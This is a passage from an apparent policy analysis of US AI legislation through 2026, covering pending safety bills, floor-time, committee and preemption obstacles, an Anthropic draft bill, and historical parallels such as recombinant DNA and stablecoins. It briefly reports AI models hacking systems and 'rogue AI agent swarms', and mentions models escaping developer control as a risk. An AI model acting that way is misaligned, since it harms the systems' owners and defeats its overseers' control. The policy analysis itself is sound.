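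Supporters then looked for another bill that could carry the legislation. In July, members of Congress moved to add three export control measures to the 2027 defense bill, and China's government objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The full House passed its defense bill on July 22. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared that text with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. The chip bill was still under consideration for the Senate's version on November 13, and five days later Rehman wrote that the final text would probably appear in December.

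### What the successful proposals had in common

The table compares the five proposals. "Text first" means that someone had introduced a bill containing the main idea before the hearing.

| Proposal | Text first? | Who would have new duties | Route through Congress | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government use of AI and research | Only for an advisory committee | Federal agencies | Spending package and defense bill | Two laws, December 2020 and January 2021 |
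| Licenses for advanced models | No | AI developers | Stand-alone proposals | No license law; later bills rely on tests and audits |
| Intimate deepfakes | Yes | People who publish the images, and online platforms | Stand-alone bill | Law, May 2025 |
| Companion chatbots | Only for age checks and related protections | Chatbot companies | Stand-alone bill | Senate committee approval, April 2026 |
| Location checks on chips | Yes | Chip exporters | Stand-alone bill, then defense bill | Under negotiation, November 2026 |

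The laws of 2020 and 2021 placed duties on the government itself. The deepfake law did affect companies, but it dealt with a narrow harm that almost nobody would defend in public. Licensing had neither advantage, because it would have restricted which companies could build or release a profitable technology, and people who agreed that advanced AI was dangerous still disagreed about whether licenses would help.

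Having a bill written before the hearing doesn't explain which proposals became law. The deepfake and chip bills were both written beforehand, but the deepfake bill became law while the chip bill was still waiting eighteen months later. The laws on government AI mostly took shape after the hearings. Bipartisan support doesn't explain the results either, since the GUARD Act stalled after a unanimous committee vote.

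Attaching a measure to a major bill brings it closer to a final vote, which helped the laws of 2020 and 2021, but opponents may still reject it. On July 1, 2025, the Senate removed a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from the budget bill.

Five cases, chosen because they followed well-known hearings, can't establish what makes an AI bill pass. They do suggest that vagueness alone doesn't explain the shortage of laws. The GUARD Act, the Chip Security Act and the FRONTIER Act all have duties and enforcement provisions far more definite than most hearing testimony, yet none had become law by the autumn of 2026. Disagreements between the chambers and other obstacles outside the hearings also matter.

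### AI safety bills pending in December 2026

The table lists the main AI safety bills awaiting final action at the end of 2026. The last column shows full-chamber votes up to Steptoe's August 3 update.

| Bill | Main requirement | Floor vote by August 3 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of advanced models must report on safety, and the largest need outside assessments | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies must be able to restrict or shut down dangerous AI systems | None |
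| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers must report certain incidents within seven days | None |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers and companies that deploy AI are liable for certain harms | None |
| GUARD Act | Companies may not offer AI companions to minors | None |
| KIDS Act | Chatbots must tell minors that they are AI systems | Passed House, June 29, 2026 |
| DEFIANCE Act | Victims can sue over sexually explicit deepfakes | Passed Senate, January 13, 2026 |
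| Chip Security Act | Exporters must use mechanisms that help verify the location of advanced AI chips | None |

Several of these bills take up ideas that surfaced in testimony in 2023. Russell wanted a kill switch for systems that broke into other computers, but didn't specify who would have to install or activate it. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain one and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to act after an incident. Companies would also have to report incidents within 15 days and could face civil penalties. The bill came three years after the testimony and had a more immediate cause. Its sponsors unveiled it in July 2026 after a hack by an OpenAI model, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

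The AI Incident Reporting Act resembles Ho's proposal for a mandatory reporting system and the duty Blumenthal asked about in July 2023. The AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI. Hawley, one of its two sponsors, had suggested such a right in the second round of questions at the Altman hearing, although this doesn't show that the hearing gave him the idea.

Some of these bills postpone deciding where to draw the line between ordinary AI systems and those that need special rules, a choice Ossoff pressed Altman to make. The AI Incident Reporting Act would leave the Commerce Department to set the thresholds for covered models and developers, and the FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce official update its thresholds. Delegating this makes sense when models change every few months, but companies would not know from the law alone whether they would stay covered.

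Any of these bills that hasn't become law, alone or as part of another act, will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

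## Obstacles to AI legislation outside the hearing room

The main obstacle to passing AI laws in Congress seems to come after detailed bills are written. If weak hearings were the main obstacle, such bills should be scarce, because nobody would have worked out what to write. The record of 2025 and 2026 better fits, though not perfectly, a pattern in which detailed bills are plentiful but stall.

Congress has plenty of draft AI legislation. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 ran to 269 pages, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Short bills can be just as specific. One would ban people from distributing deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates to influence an election or raise money, but Steptoe still listed it as "Introduced" in August 2026.

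Some proposals remain vague. Cruz's AI framework of September 2025 included a written bill, the SANDBOX Act, that would require the White House science office to set up a federal program for trying out AI products. But according to Mondaq, another part of the framework only called on Congress to "Clarify Federal Standards to Prevent Burdensome State AI Regulations". The lack of bill text was also a better explanation for the lack of AI legislation in 2023, when no pending bill required licenses for advanced models.

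Lawmakers have written many AI bills but have not agreed on one. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) describes them as "all over the map" even within their own parties. Cruz wants fewer rules, while Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Better hearings might help members choose between such bills, so hearings may still be partly to blame. Most bills on any subject fail, and explaining why AI bills do requires looking at what happens after they are written.

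### Party leaders and floor time

The majority party's leaders in each chamber decide which bills reach the floor. A bill can therefore wait indefinitely for a vote even after a committee approves it unanimously, as the Senate Judiciary Committee did with the GUARD Act. In September 2026, House leaders had to decide whether to keep members in Washington to work on AI.

Early that month, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the race to build self-improving AI might lead to human extinction, according to IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals. Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also publicly expressed fears. On September 14, CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) that a group of House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the coming recess until the House passed AI safeguards.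 The Democrats acknowledged that "reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate AI.

Hawley and Blumenthal were more specific. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that they pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their almost year-old bill for a federal testing program. They argued that recent hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the danger.

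Johnson refused to delay the recess. According to *US House leaves for campaign break without action on AI, affordability* (Shutt, 2026), he said the House task force's December 2024 report meant Congress would not be "caught flat-footed". Moments later, he said members couldn't yet turn its recommendations into a bill because "nobody in the room knows yet what that should look like". He wanted AI companies to regulate themselves. The House left on September 16, with 20 voting days scheduled for the rest of the year.

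AI was only one reason Republican leaders had the House leave a day early. They also wanted to give vulnerable members more time to campaign. The early departure also stopped Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, from forcing a vote on impeaching the defense secretary. A single member can force a vote on impeachment, but not on an ordinary AI bill. *House Republicans may stick around* (Wu, 2026) reports that two weeks before, House leaders had denied that they would leave early and mentioned the annual defense bill as unfinished work.

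The recess shows that a detailed bill with sponsors from both parties can fail to get a vote for reasons unrelated to its wording. Even if lawmakers had stayed in session, the bill might not have become law. If contested, it would still have needed 60 Senate votes, and President Trump had just dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX".

Leaders can also speed a bill up. IAPP cites a report that John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, was negotiating an AI safety bill with Cruz and Klobuchar in September. People familiar with the talks thought it was the only realistic chance of passing such a law before the November election, but none passed by then.

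### Overlapping committees

AI falls within the jurisdiction of more than two dozen committees, according to the Federal Bar Association. At least eight of them held hearings on AI within six months. When a bill covers subjects that belong to several committees, each committee can delay it or demand changes to its part.

Lieu and Obernolte, who had led the House task force, put together a package of AI measures. PYMNTS (2026) noted that several House committees would have to consider and vote on the relevant sections, and described the package as "something of a placeholder" until the next Congress. A narrower bill needs the consent of fewer chairs. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, for example, went through one committee in each chamber.

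Several members have proposed new committees for AI. Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called in September for a bipartisan select committee in the Senate (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Lieu privately suggested one for the House. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a joint committee of both chambers modeled on the one Congress created for atomic energy in 1946.

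On November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the candidates to lead the Senate's Democrats, to ask for a select committee with the "power and resources" to help the Senate keep pace with AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He said it would complement the existing committees and keep a "constant spotlight" on AI. He also thought it would help voters see Democrats as the party to trust on the issue. In *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026), the Associated Press described the letter as part of a wider debate among Senate Democrats about how to establish guardrails quickly.

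The committee's usefulness would depend heavily on whether it could mark up bills, which Hickenlooper didn't specify. If it couldn't, it would hold more hearings and pass its advice to the same chairs who control AI bills now. Those chairs would have reason to resist giving it that power, because it would take jurisdiction from them.

The evidence that committee rivalry has stopped AI bills is thin. Faisal (2026) makes the claim in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, but relies on a New York Times report that also listed the slow pace of lawmaking as a cause. Rivalry also doesn't explain what happened to the GUARD Act in the Senate, since the bill had already cleared its committee.

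### Federal rules and state laws

A broad federal AI law has to settle which state laws remain in force. Some members of Congress will accept federal rules only if those rules replace state ones, while others will reject any federal law that weakens their own states' laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the first group has "deep reservations" about a bill that doesn't limit regulation at some level of government (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

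The ten-year ban in the 2025 budget bill offered the second group no federal rules in return, and the Senate removed it that July by a vote of 99 to 1. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans tried again in November to find support for preemption.

The White House then used an executive order to oppose state AI laws. According to Legis1's *AI on Capitol Hill*, it also kept pursuing a moratorium in Congress, which had not chosen a bill to carry it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that EPIC has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase state laws.

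At a hearing on the White House's AI Action Plan, Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, said Congress should not override the states "while here in Congress, we do nothing to pass legislation ourselves", according to WCBM's *White House continues its push to advance AI action plan*. The 2026 proposals partly answered this objection by offering federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal rules for AI companies |
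|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May 2025 | Most AI-specific laws, for ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on AI development, for three years | Audits of the largest developers twice a year |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on frontier AI, such as California's | Reports, audits and a power to suspend dangerous models |

House Democrats rejected the June draft within hours, even though one of its two sponsors, Trahan, was a Democrat. The narrower version in the FRONTIER Act had not become law by December.

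A stalemate in Congress hurts people who want a single national AI rule more than people who support state laws. State laws stay in force while Congress disagrees, and states keep passing more, so their supporters can wait more easily. Supporters of a national rule lose ground each month, as the Washington Examiner commentary *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court* complains.

### Lobbying and the Anthropic draft

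Companies can draft bills as well as lobby against them. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Cimino said that Anthropic had shared the draft with a few congressional offices because policymakers wanted to see how the company's policy ideas would look as legislation. The draft gave those offices legislative language, which they seldom get from hearings.

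Anthropic's draft AI safety bill was far more specific than most testimony. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), it would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department.

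The draft scores 4, and AI safety advocates hated it. The table shows the main differences between the draft and the FRONTIER Act, based on Hashim's (2026) comparison in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

| Issue | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need a license | Can certify themselves |
| Stopping a dangerous model | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend it | The department must persuade a federal court |
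| State power to suspend models over catastrophic risk | Not explicitly barred | Barred |
| Raising standards later | The Commerce Department can update some rules | Congress would have to pass another law |

Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that a court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft didn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Hashim praised Anthropic's sections on company security, escaped models and automated AI research, which he considered better than the FRONTIER Act's.

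Cimino defended the role of the courts because the power to halt a model is large and a government could abuse it. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied that some AI disasters would be irreversible, so the government should be able to suspend a model first and argue about it in court later. Cimino said the draft's damage thresholds came from California law but might need another look. He also called the wording on preemption "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

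The draft was weaker than what Amodei had recommended to senators in July 2023, which was pre-release testing under NIST. According to Hashim, the draft would never let the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Although Cimino said the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law, a company's testimony may not reliably predict the text it later offers.

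Massie thinks this kind of influence is decisive. He argued that technology executives write the rules for their own industry and fund politicians' campaigns, and that Congress won't "bite the hand that feeds it", according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The Anthropic case supports his claim that executives write the rules, but it doesn't show that lobbying has stopped any particular AI bill. The backlash pushed Anthropic toward rewriting its own bill.

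### Executive action instead of a statute

A president can act on AI without waiting for Congress. By August 2026, the Trump administration had banned imports of new Chinese humanoid robots and issued an order on advanced AI and security, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). In September, Trump said leading technology companies had signed an accord to "self-police" AI development, the Associated Press reported.

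Executive orders are quick, but the next president can cancel them. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day back in office. An order must also be based on powers that the Constitution or an existing law gives the president, so it can't create a new crime or right to sue.

Executive action can make legislation seem less urgent, but it can also give Congress a reason to legislate. Mowshowitz cites Anthropic's Fable 5 as evidence that the government can, in practice, take a model down, but writes that it did so in a "terrible ad hoc fashion". He wants a formal procedure that companies could quickly challenge in court. Only Congress can make such a procedure last beyond one administration.

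### The case for waiting

Some members think Congress is right not to pass broad AI rules yet. In their view, the lack of a bill after a hearing may be harmless and may even prevent harm.

Existing laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products apply whether or not someone uses AI, and export controls already restrict the sale of advanced chips. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told Newsweek that targeting particular harms, or using product liability and stronger export controls, might be a better way to limit AI than pausing the whole industry.

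Congress could also write bad rules. Johnson argued that it lacked up-to-date information because the leading AI companies had moved far beyond what the task force described in 2024. A threshold that looks sensible this year may soon cover harmless products or miss dangerous ones. Congress is slow to correct its mistakes, and a bad rule could hurt small firms and American competitiveness. Altman warned senators that a new agency might do the same. Critics of Anthropic's draft similarly complained that it would lock in weak standards.

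Liability law has a weakness as a defense against catastrophe because a lawsuit usually comes after the harm. Johnson said companies that wanted to slow down should do so, but under self-regulation, a company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. Amodei has argued for strong regulation to pace development in democracies, along with chip controls to hold China back.

Johnson's point about information is a good reason not to base detailed technical standards on a two-year-old report. It is a weaker reason to reject reporting duties and outside evaluations, which would give the government some of the information he said it lacked. Congress could also give a rule an expiry date or let an agency update the rule's thresholds.

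Johnson and Trump openly opposed new regulation in September 2026, so at least part of the delay is deliberate. But not everyone in their party wanted to delay. Hawley wanted a vote on his testing bill, and Obernolte was promoting the FRONTIER Act. The administration also can't get everything it wants by waiting, because a moratorium on state AI laws would require an act of Congress.

### Control of Congress from January 2027

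Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027. They will choose the House Speaker, chair the committees and decide what reaches the floor, as Republicans do now. Senator Hickenlooper's office said they could hold up to 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Trump will still be president and can veto what they pass.

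## Hearings on earlier technologies and the laws that followed

Many of the obstacles to AI bills also arose when Congress tried to regulate earlier technologies. Bills to regulate genetic engineering stalled in the late 1970s, partly because of a dispute over state and local rules much like the current one over AI. Committees have since held hearings on children's online privacy, nanotechnology, consumer privacy and cryptocurrency. Comparing these five cases can help show whether AI hearings are unusually unproductive.

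### Recombinant DNA, 1977

Biologists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms, often inside bacteria. When the method was new, some feared that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. They agreed to postpone certain experiments, and a conference at Asilomar, California, recommended safety precautions in February 1975. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, Donald Fredrickson was responsible for turning these into detailed guidelines. He directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, and he issued the guidelines on June 23, 1976.

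The guidelines covered only research with NIH support. Other federal agencies soon adopted them for their own grants, but private companies could ignore them. Some cities began to act alone. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, stopped recombinant DNA research for about seven months.

Four congressional committees held hearings on recombinant DNA in 1977 (Johnson, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, 1982). A House science subcommittee met on twelve days without a bill, and its senior Republican hoped to "separate fact from fiction". *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (House Committee on Science and Technology, 1977) lists 18 main witnesses in the first five days. Most were scientists, and three represented companies or the drug makers' trade association.

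The House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment was already considering bills on March 17, when Fredrickson brought it the elements of a law that an interagency committee had agreed on three days earlier. According to the hearing transcript, *Bills H.R. 4759, H.R. 3191 and H.R. 4232* (1977), facilities that made or used recombinant DNA would need licenses and would have to register their projects. The Department of Health, Education and Welfare would be in charge, and the federal standards would override state and local ones. The plan scores 4. Fredrickson said that 16 to 20 agencies with overlapping responsibilities had reached a complete consensus on it, and the subcommittee's chairman, Paul Rogers, agreed that this was unusual.

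Senator Edward Kennedy introduced a bill based on the plan on April 1 and then rewrote it heavily. It cleared his committee in July, and a House bill cleared its committees the next spring, but neither reached the floor. Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* counts 12 bills in that Congress, *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) counts 14 between mid-1976 and the end of 1978, and none became law.

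Members hardly disagreed about safety. In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a House staff memo, Zimmerman writes that everyone involved in drafting the bills expected the standards to be the NIH guidelines. But members argued over the many administrative details in the 1977 bills, and amendments on minor procedures slowed the markups. Rogers and the full committee's chairman, Harley Staggers, therefore backed a simpler bill in 1978. It would have applied the guidelines to everyone for two years, set fines of $5,000, and created a commission to study what should come next. This bill was still definite enough to score 4, but it also failed.

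Zimmerman expected the most intense debate to be over preemption. Chira reported in *Red Tape and DNA* in June 1978 that Harvard wanted federal rules to override those of Cambridge and lobbied hard for them. It formed a group called "Friends of DNA" with two other universities, and the group hired a lobbyist. Staggers asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a bill, though committee staff said the result contained procedural errors. Environmental groups opposed a strong override, and Kennedy wanted to let local governments set stricter rules. The executive branch was also divided. A White House aide told Chira that the administration's original bill had contained no override, despite the agencies' plan, and that he would hate to undo Cambridge's compromise.

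Scientists had also turned against the bills. An early one included penalties of up to a year in prison, and researchers and their organizations appealed to Congress. Meanwhile, the danger began to look smaller. By 1978, NIH had found its original guidelines unnecessarily strict. In January 1980 it relaxed the precautions for some work with the bacterial strain used in about 80 percent of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain from the guidelines.

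The lack of a law seems to have done little damage. Most companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, and the National Library of Medicine reports that three decades of research produced no accidental new epidemic. Fredrickson had preferred guidelines because NIH could revise them more easily than Congress could revise a statute. But his first version had no procedure for revision and stayed nearly unchanged for two and a half years. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff made the more basic objection that an agency shouldn't regulate research it also funds. Still, the case is a reason not to treat every unenacted proposal as a policy failure.

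### Children's online privacy, 1998

In 1996, the Center for Media Education, a campaign group, published a report on websites aimed at children. Its successor, the Center for Digital Democracy, credits the report in *Web of Deception* with a key role in winning support for a law, although a campaign group has reason to rate its influence highly. The FTC supplied stronger evidence in June 1998, with a survey finding that 89 percent of 212 children's sites collected personal information from children. An FTC commissioner told a congressional subcommittee that these sites appeared not to ask for parents' permission.

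Senators Richard Bryan and John McCain introduced a bill on July 17. According to ProPublica's summary, it required the FTC to write rules for commercial websites that collected information from children under 16. For children under 13, a site would need a parent's verifiable consent. The consent rule scores 4, with the FTC as enforcer. The agency had already told Congress that its own recommendations would fit within the bill (FTC (1998)), so the committee had specific text and an expert agency willing to defend it.

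FTC chairman Robert Pitofsky testified in support of the bill at the Senate hearing on September 23 (*Protection of Children's Privacy on the World Wide Web*, 1998). Congress then put the children's privacy act into the large spending package for 1999, according to a congressional summary that International Information Programs republished. The act became law in October, about a month after the hearing and four months after the FTC's report.

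The proposal was two months old by the time of the hearing, so the hearing can't have been its source. The hearing may have reassured senators that the agency responsible for the rules wanted them and thought they would work. Like the AI laws of 2020 and 2021, the bill could also be attached to other legislation that was ready to move.

In July 1998, the FTC outlined a model for a general online privacy law that would have required websites to follow four basic information practices and given industry an incentive to write its own guidelines. Congress did not enact it. Two years later, the agency concluded that self-regulation wasn't enough and asked more firmly for a general law. The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing within days, but FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation; Senate Committee Expresses Interest* reports that the committee considered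 no specific legislative approach. Most members seemed interested in some kind of law, but Congress again did not pass one.

These two proposals are useful to compare because the same agency made both to the same chamber within two years. Only the narrow one passed. But it also protected children, who attract more sympathy than adult shoppers do, so its scope may not be the reason it passed.

### Nanotechnology, 2003

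Nanotechnology is the making of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules. The main purpose of the legislation was to make permanent the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which the government already had to coordinate research. Senator Ron Wyden had introduced a bill in the previous Congress that passed the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously but never got a floor vote, according to Internet News' *Nanotechnology Hits Congressional Fast Track*. He introduced an identical bill on January 16, 2003, according to NIH's legislative office.

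The House Science Committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, introduced a similar bill with Mike Honda in February. The committee examined both the subject and the bill at a two-hour hearing on March 19, which it had announced in a charter (House Science Committee, 2003). SpaceNews lists as witnesses researchers from IBM, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Cornell University, an investor, and a White House science official. The expert witnesses endorsed the bill.

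The 2003 nanotechnology hearing was friendly. Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech hearing gets Congress thinking on a grand small scale* (2003) reported that Senator George Allen, a sponsor of the Senate bill, quoted Proverbs, Tennyson and Tocqueville in his testimony. The American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2003) reported that members, witnesses and the White House were close to agreement on the legislation. Seven weeks after the hearing, the House passed its bill 405 to 19 (NIH, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*).

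The Senate took longer. Its Commerce Committee held a hearing on May 1 and published its report on September 15 (Senate Commerce Committee, *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, 2003). Both chambers approved the final text in November. *Congress Greenlights Nanotechnology R&D Measure* (Carlson, 2003) put the research money at nearly $3.7 billion and noted that the National Science Foundation would lead the work. The president signed the act on December 3 (NIH, *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*).

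The act scores 3 because it has no enforcer. It funded agencies and researchers and required nothing of companies, which helps explain why hardly anyone opposed it, but it still took two Congresses to pass.

### Consumer privacy since 2018

Mark Zuckerberg testified to both chambers in April 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their consent. California passed a broad privacy law that summer. In September, the Senate Commerce Committee invited AT&T, Apple, Amazon, Charter, Google and Twitter to discuss what Congress should do. CDT's *Congress, Set a Strong Privacy Baseline for US Citizens* described industry as "pleading with Congress" for a federal law.

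All six companies wanted that law to override California's, a concrete request that EFF complained about in *Consumer Privacy Hearing No One Representing Consumers* (2018). John Thune, the committee's chairman, acknowledged the "angst" over the industry-only panel and promised hearings with more varied witnesses.

The committee kept that promise on May 1, 2019, when it heard from Ireland's data protection commissioner and the American Civil Liberties Union, according to WilmerHale's *Senate Holds Hearing on Consumer Perspectives* (2019). But this was its third hearing of the session on the principles of a privacy law, and it did not hold one on legislative proposals until December. Two former FTC commissioners testified at the December hearing, one of whom now worked for Microsoft.

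At the Senate Commerce Committee hearings that Waldman counted, executives defined privacy as a matter of individual choice. The committee used similar language. According to McDermott+'s *Examining Legislative Proposals to Protect Consumer Privacy Data* (2019), the purpose of the December hearing was to discuss how to give consumers more "security, transparency, choice, and control". We can't tell from this whether the senators took the idea from the executives or already held it.

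Other witnesses challenged this definition of privacy as choice. At a Senate hearing in early 2019, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog argued that privacy also involved dignity, autonomy and relationships of trust, according to Project DISCO, a technology industry blog. Still, Congress can write a precise rule based on choice, as it did in the children's privacy law of 1998, which leaves the choice to a parent.

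Congress also held plenty of privacy hearings and considered plenty of bills. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, counted 13 data privacy hearings at the House Energy and Commerce Committee in 2023 and 2024 alone. The committee or its subcommittees marked up detailed privacy legislation in two successive Congresses, one under each party. A targeted privacy measure became law, but the general bill stalled. According to Miller, the American Privacy Rights Act appeared dead by the time the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on privacy and AI on July 11, 2024.

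A year later, senators were again discussing principles. Hendrix's transcript shows that Marsha Blackburn opened a Judiciary subcommittee hearing by saying it would explore the "core principles" of a national privacy framework and which kinds of data deserved protection. *Testimony of Joel Thayer* (2025) dates the hearing to July 30, more than six years after the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on "policy principles". In *Protecting the Virtual You*, the privacy group EPIC pointed out that it had been asking Congress for a comprehensive law for over 25 years.

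Some repetition is reasonable because the technology changed and new members arrived. But companies, advocates and committee staff had known each other's positions for years, and another hearing could do little to settle what would happen to California's law.

### Stablecoins, 2013 to 2025

The Senate Homeland Security Committee held an early hearing on digital currencies in November 2013, when the main worry was crime. Officials from the Treasury, the Justice Department and the Secret Service testified, along with people from the young industry.

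Stablecoins became a separate issue in 2019, when Facebook announced its own currency and both chambers questioned the executive in charge of it. In November 2021, a group of federal financial regulators led by the Treasury recommended that Congress let only insured banks issue stablecoins. The following May, a large stablecoin called TerraUSD collapsed, and its holders lost billions of dollars. Congress now had both a recommendation from regulators and an example of the harm, but it took another three years to pass a law.

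Senator Bill Hagerty introduced the GENIUS Act in February 2025, with the Senate Banking Committee's chairman among the cosponsors. King & Spalding's *Stablecoin Legislation Has Left the Stable* describes it as one of three leading stablecoin bills. House Republicans released their own draft that month and introduced a companion bill in March. According to Ripon Advance's *Republicans applaud new law on digital assets*, Bryan Steil, a sponsor of the House bill, credited the final act to months of work between the chambers.

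The Senate passed the GENIUS Act by 68 to 30 on June 17, and the House followed by 308 to 122 on July 17, according to Paul Hastings' *The GENIUS Act*. President Trump had urged the House to pass the bill unchanged, which avoided a negotiation between the chambers over different texts. He signed it on July 18. The official legislative history at GovInfo (2025) confirms the dates.

The Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* explains that the act generally requires companies that issue payment stablecoins to get approval from a federal or state regulator. This licensing rule scores 4. AI developers have so far avoided this kind of rule, but stablecoin companies had more reason to want one, since a license can persuade banks and customers that a token is safe to use. The Senate Banking Committee's *President Trump's Signature on GENIUS Act Delivers for the American People*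 praised the act for bringing "regulatory clarity" to the industry, and PYMNTS reported that several of the largest banks welcomed it.

### The five cases compared

The table lists the five cases. The times start from different points because not every subject had a clear first event.

| | Recombinant DNA | Children's privacy | Nanotechnology | Consumer privacy | Stablecoins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
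| What prompted the hearings | Scientists' fear of accidents | FTC survey of websites | Plan to make a research program permanent | Cambridge Analytica and California's law | Crime, then Facebook's currency |
| Main witnesses | Scientists and officials | FTC officials | Scientists, an investor and a White House official | Technology companies, later also advocates and a regulator | Officials and industry |
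| Text available | Bills and an agency plan | Bill and FTC proposals | Bills | None at first, bills by December 2019 | None in 2013, several bills in 2025 |
| Main proposal | Licenses for facilities | Parents' consent | Coordinated research funding | General rules on personal data | Approval for issuers |
| Result | No law | Law, October 1998 | Law, December 2003 | No general law by July 2025 | Law, July 2025 |
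| Time to enactment | None enacted | 4 months from FTC report | 8 months from House hearing | None enacted | Nearly 12 years from 2013 hearing |

The number of hearings doesn't predict the result. One House committee held 13 hearings on privacy in two years without producing a general privacy law, while the nanotechnology bill needed little more than a friendly morning hearing in the House. A subject may even get more hearings because its legislation is stalled, since a chair who can't get the votes for a bill can still schedule a hearing.

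Four features might explain why some subjects ended in a law. The next table shows which cases had them.

| Case | Narrow subject | Agency plan | Industry wanted legal certainty | Visible harm | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Yes | Partly: universities wanted uniform rules | No | No |
| Children's privacy | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Nanotechnology | Yes | Existing program | No: it wanted research support | No | Yes |
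| Consumer privacy | No | FTC request in 2000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stablecoins | Yes | Recommendations in 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A narrow subject is the factor most closely associated with passage, since all three laws had one and the broadest proposal failed. The stablecoin case offers some further evidence. The House passed a wider bill on digital asset markets on the same day as the GENIUS Act, but the Senate had not yet passed the wider bill when Trump signed the GENIUS Act. However, the recombinant DNA proposals were also narrow, and they did not become law.

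An agency plan speeds up drafting and gives members evidence that someone is prepared to run the program. Having such a plan worked well in 1998. The agencies' plan in 1977 was at least as complete, but it couldn't settle a political dispute about local control. Industry demand is a weak predictor of legislation for a similar reason. Companies wanted certainty about privacy in 2018, but by that they meant ending California's law, which privacy advocates wanted to keep.

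Visible harm doesn't explain which hearings led to laws either. Congress funded nanotechnology without such harm, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal led to years of hearings but no general privacy law. Harm probably helps most when it makes a particular remedy obvious. If websites collect children's details without asking their parents, Congress can require the websites to ask. But the misuse of Facebook data could have justified anything from a new privacy agency to a clearer consent form.

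Preemption fits the results better than any of the four. Both failures involved a hard fight over whether federal rules should replace stricter state or local ones. The nanotechnology act avoided the problem because it regulated nobody. The GENIUS Act compromised by letting issuers with no more than $10 billion in stablecoins choose state regulation. In 1998, Congress didn't have to decide whether to override a law like California's, which came twenty years later. But preemption emerged as an explanation only after the results were known, so it needs testing on other cases before anyone relies on it.

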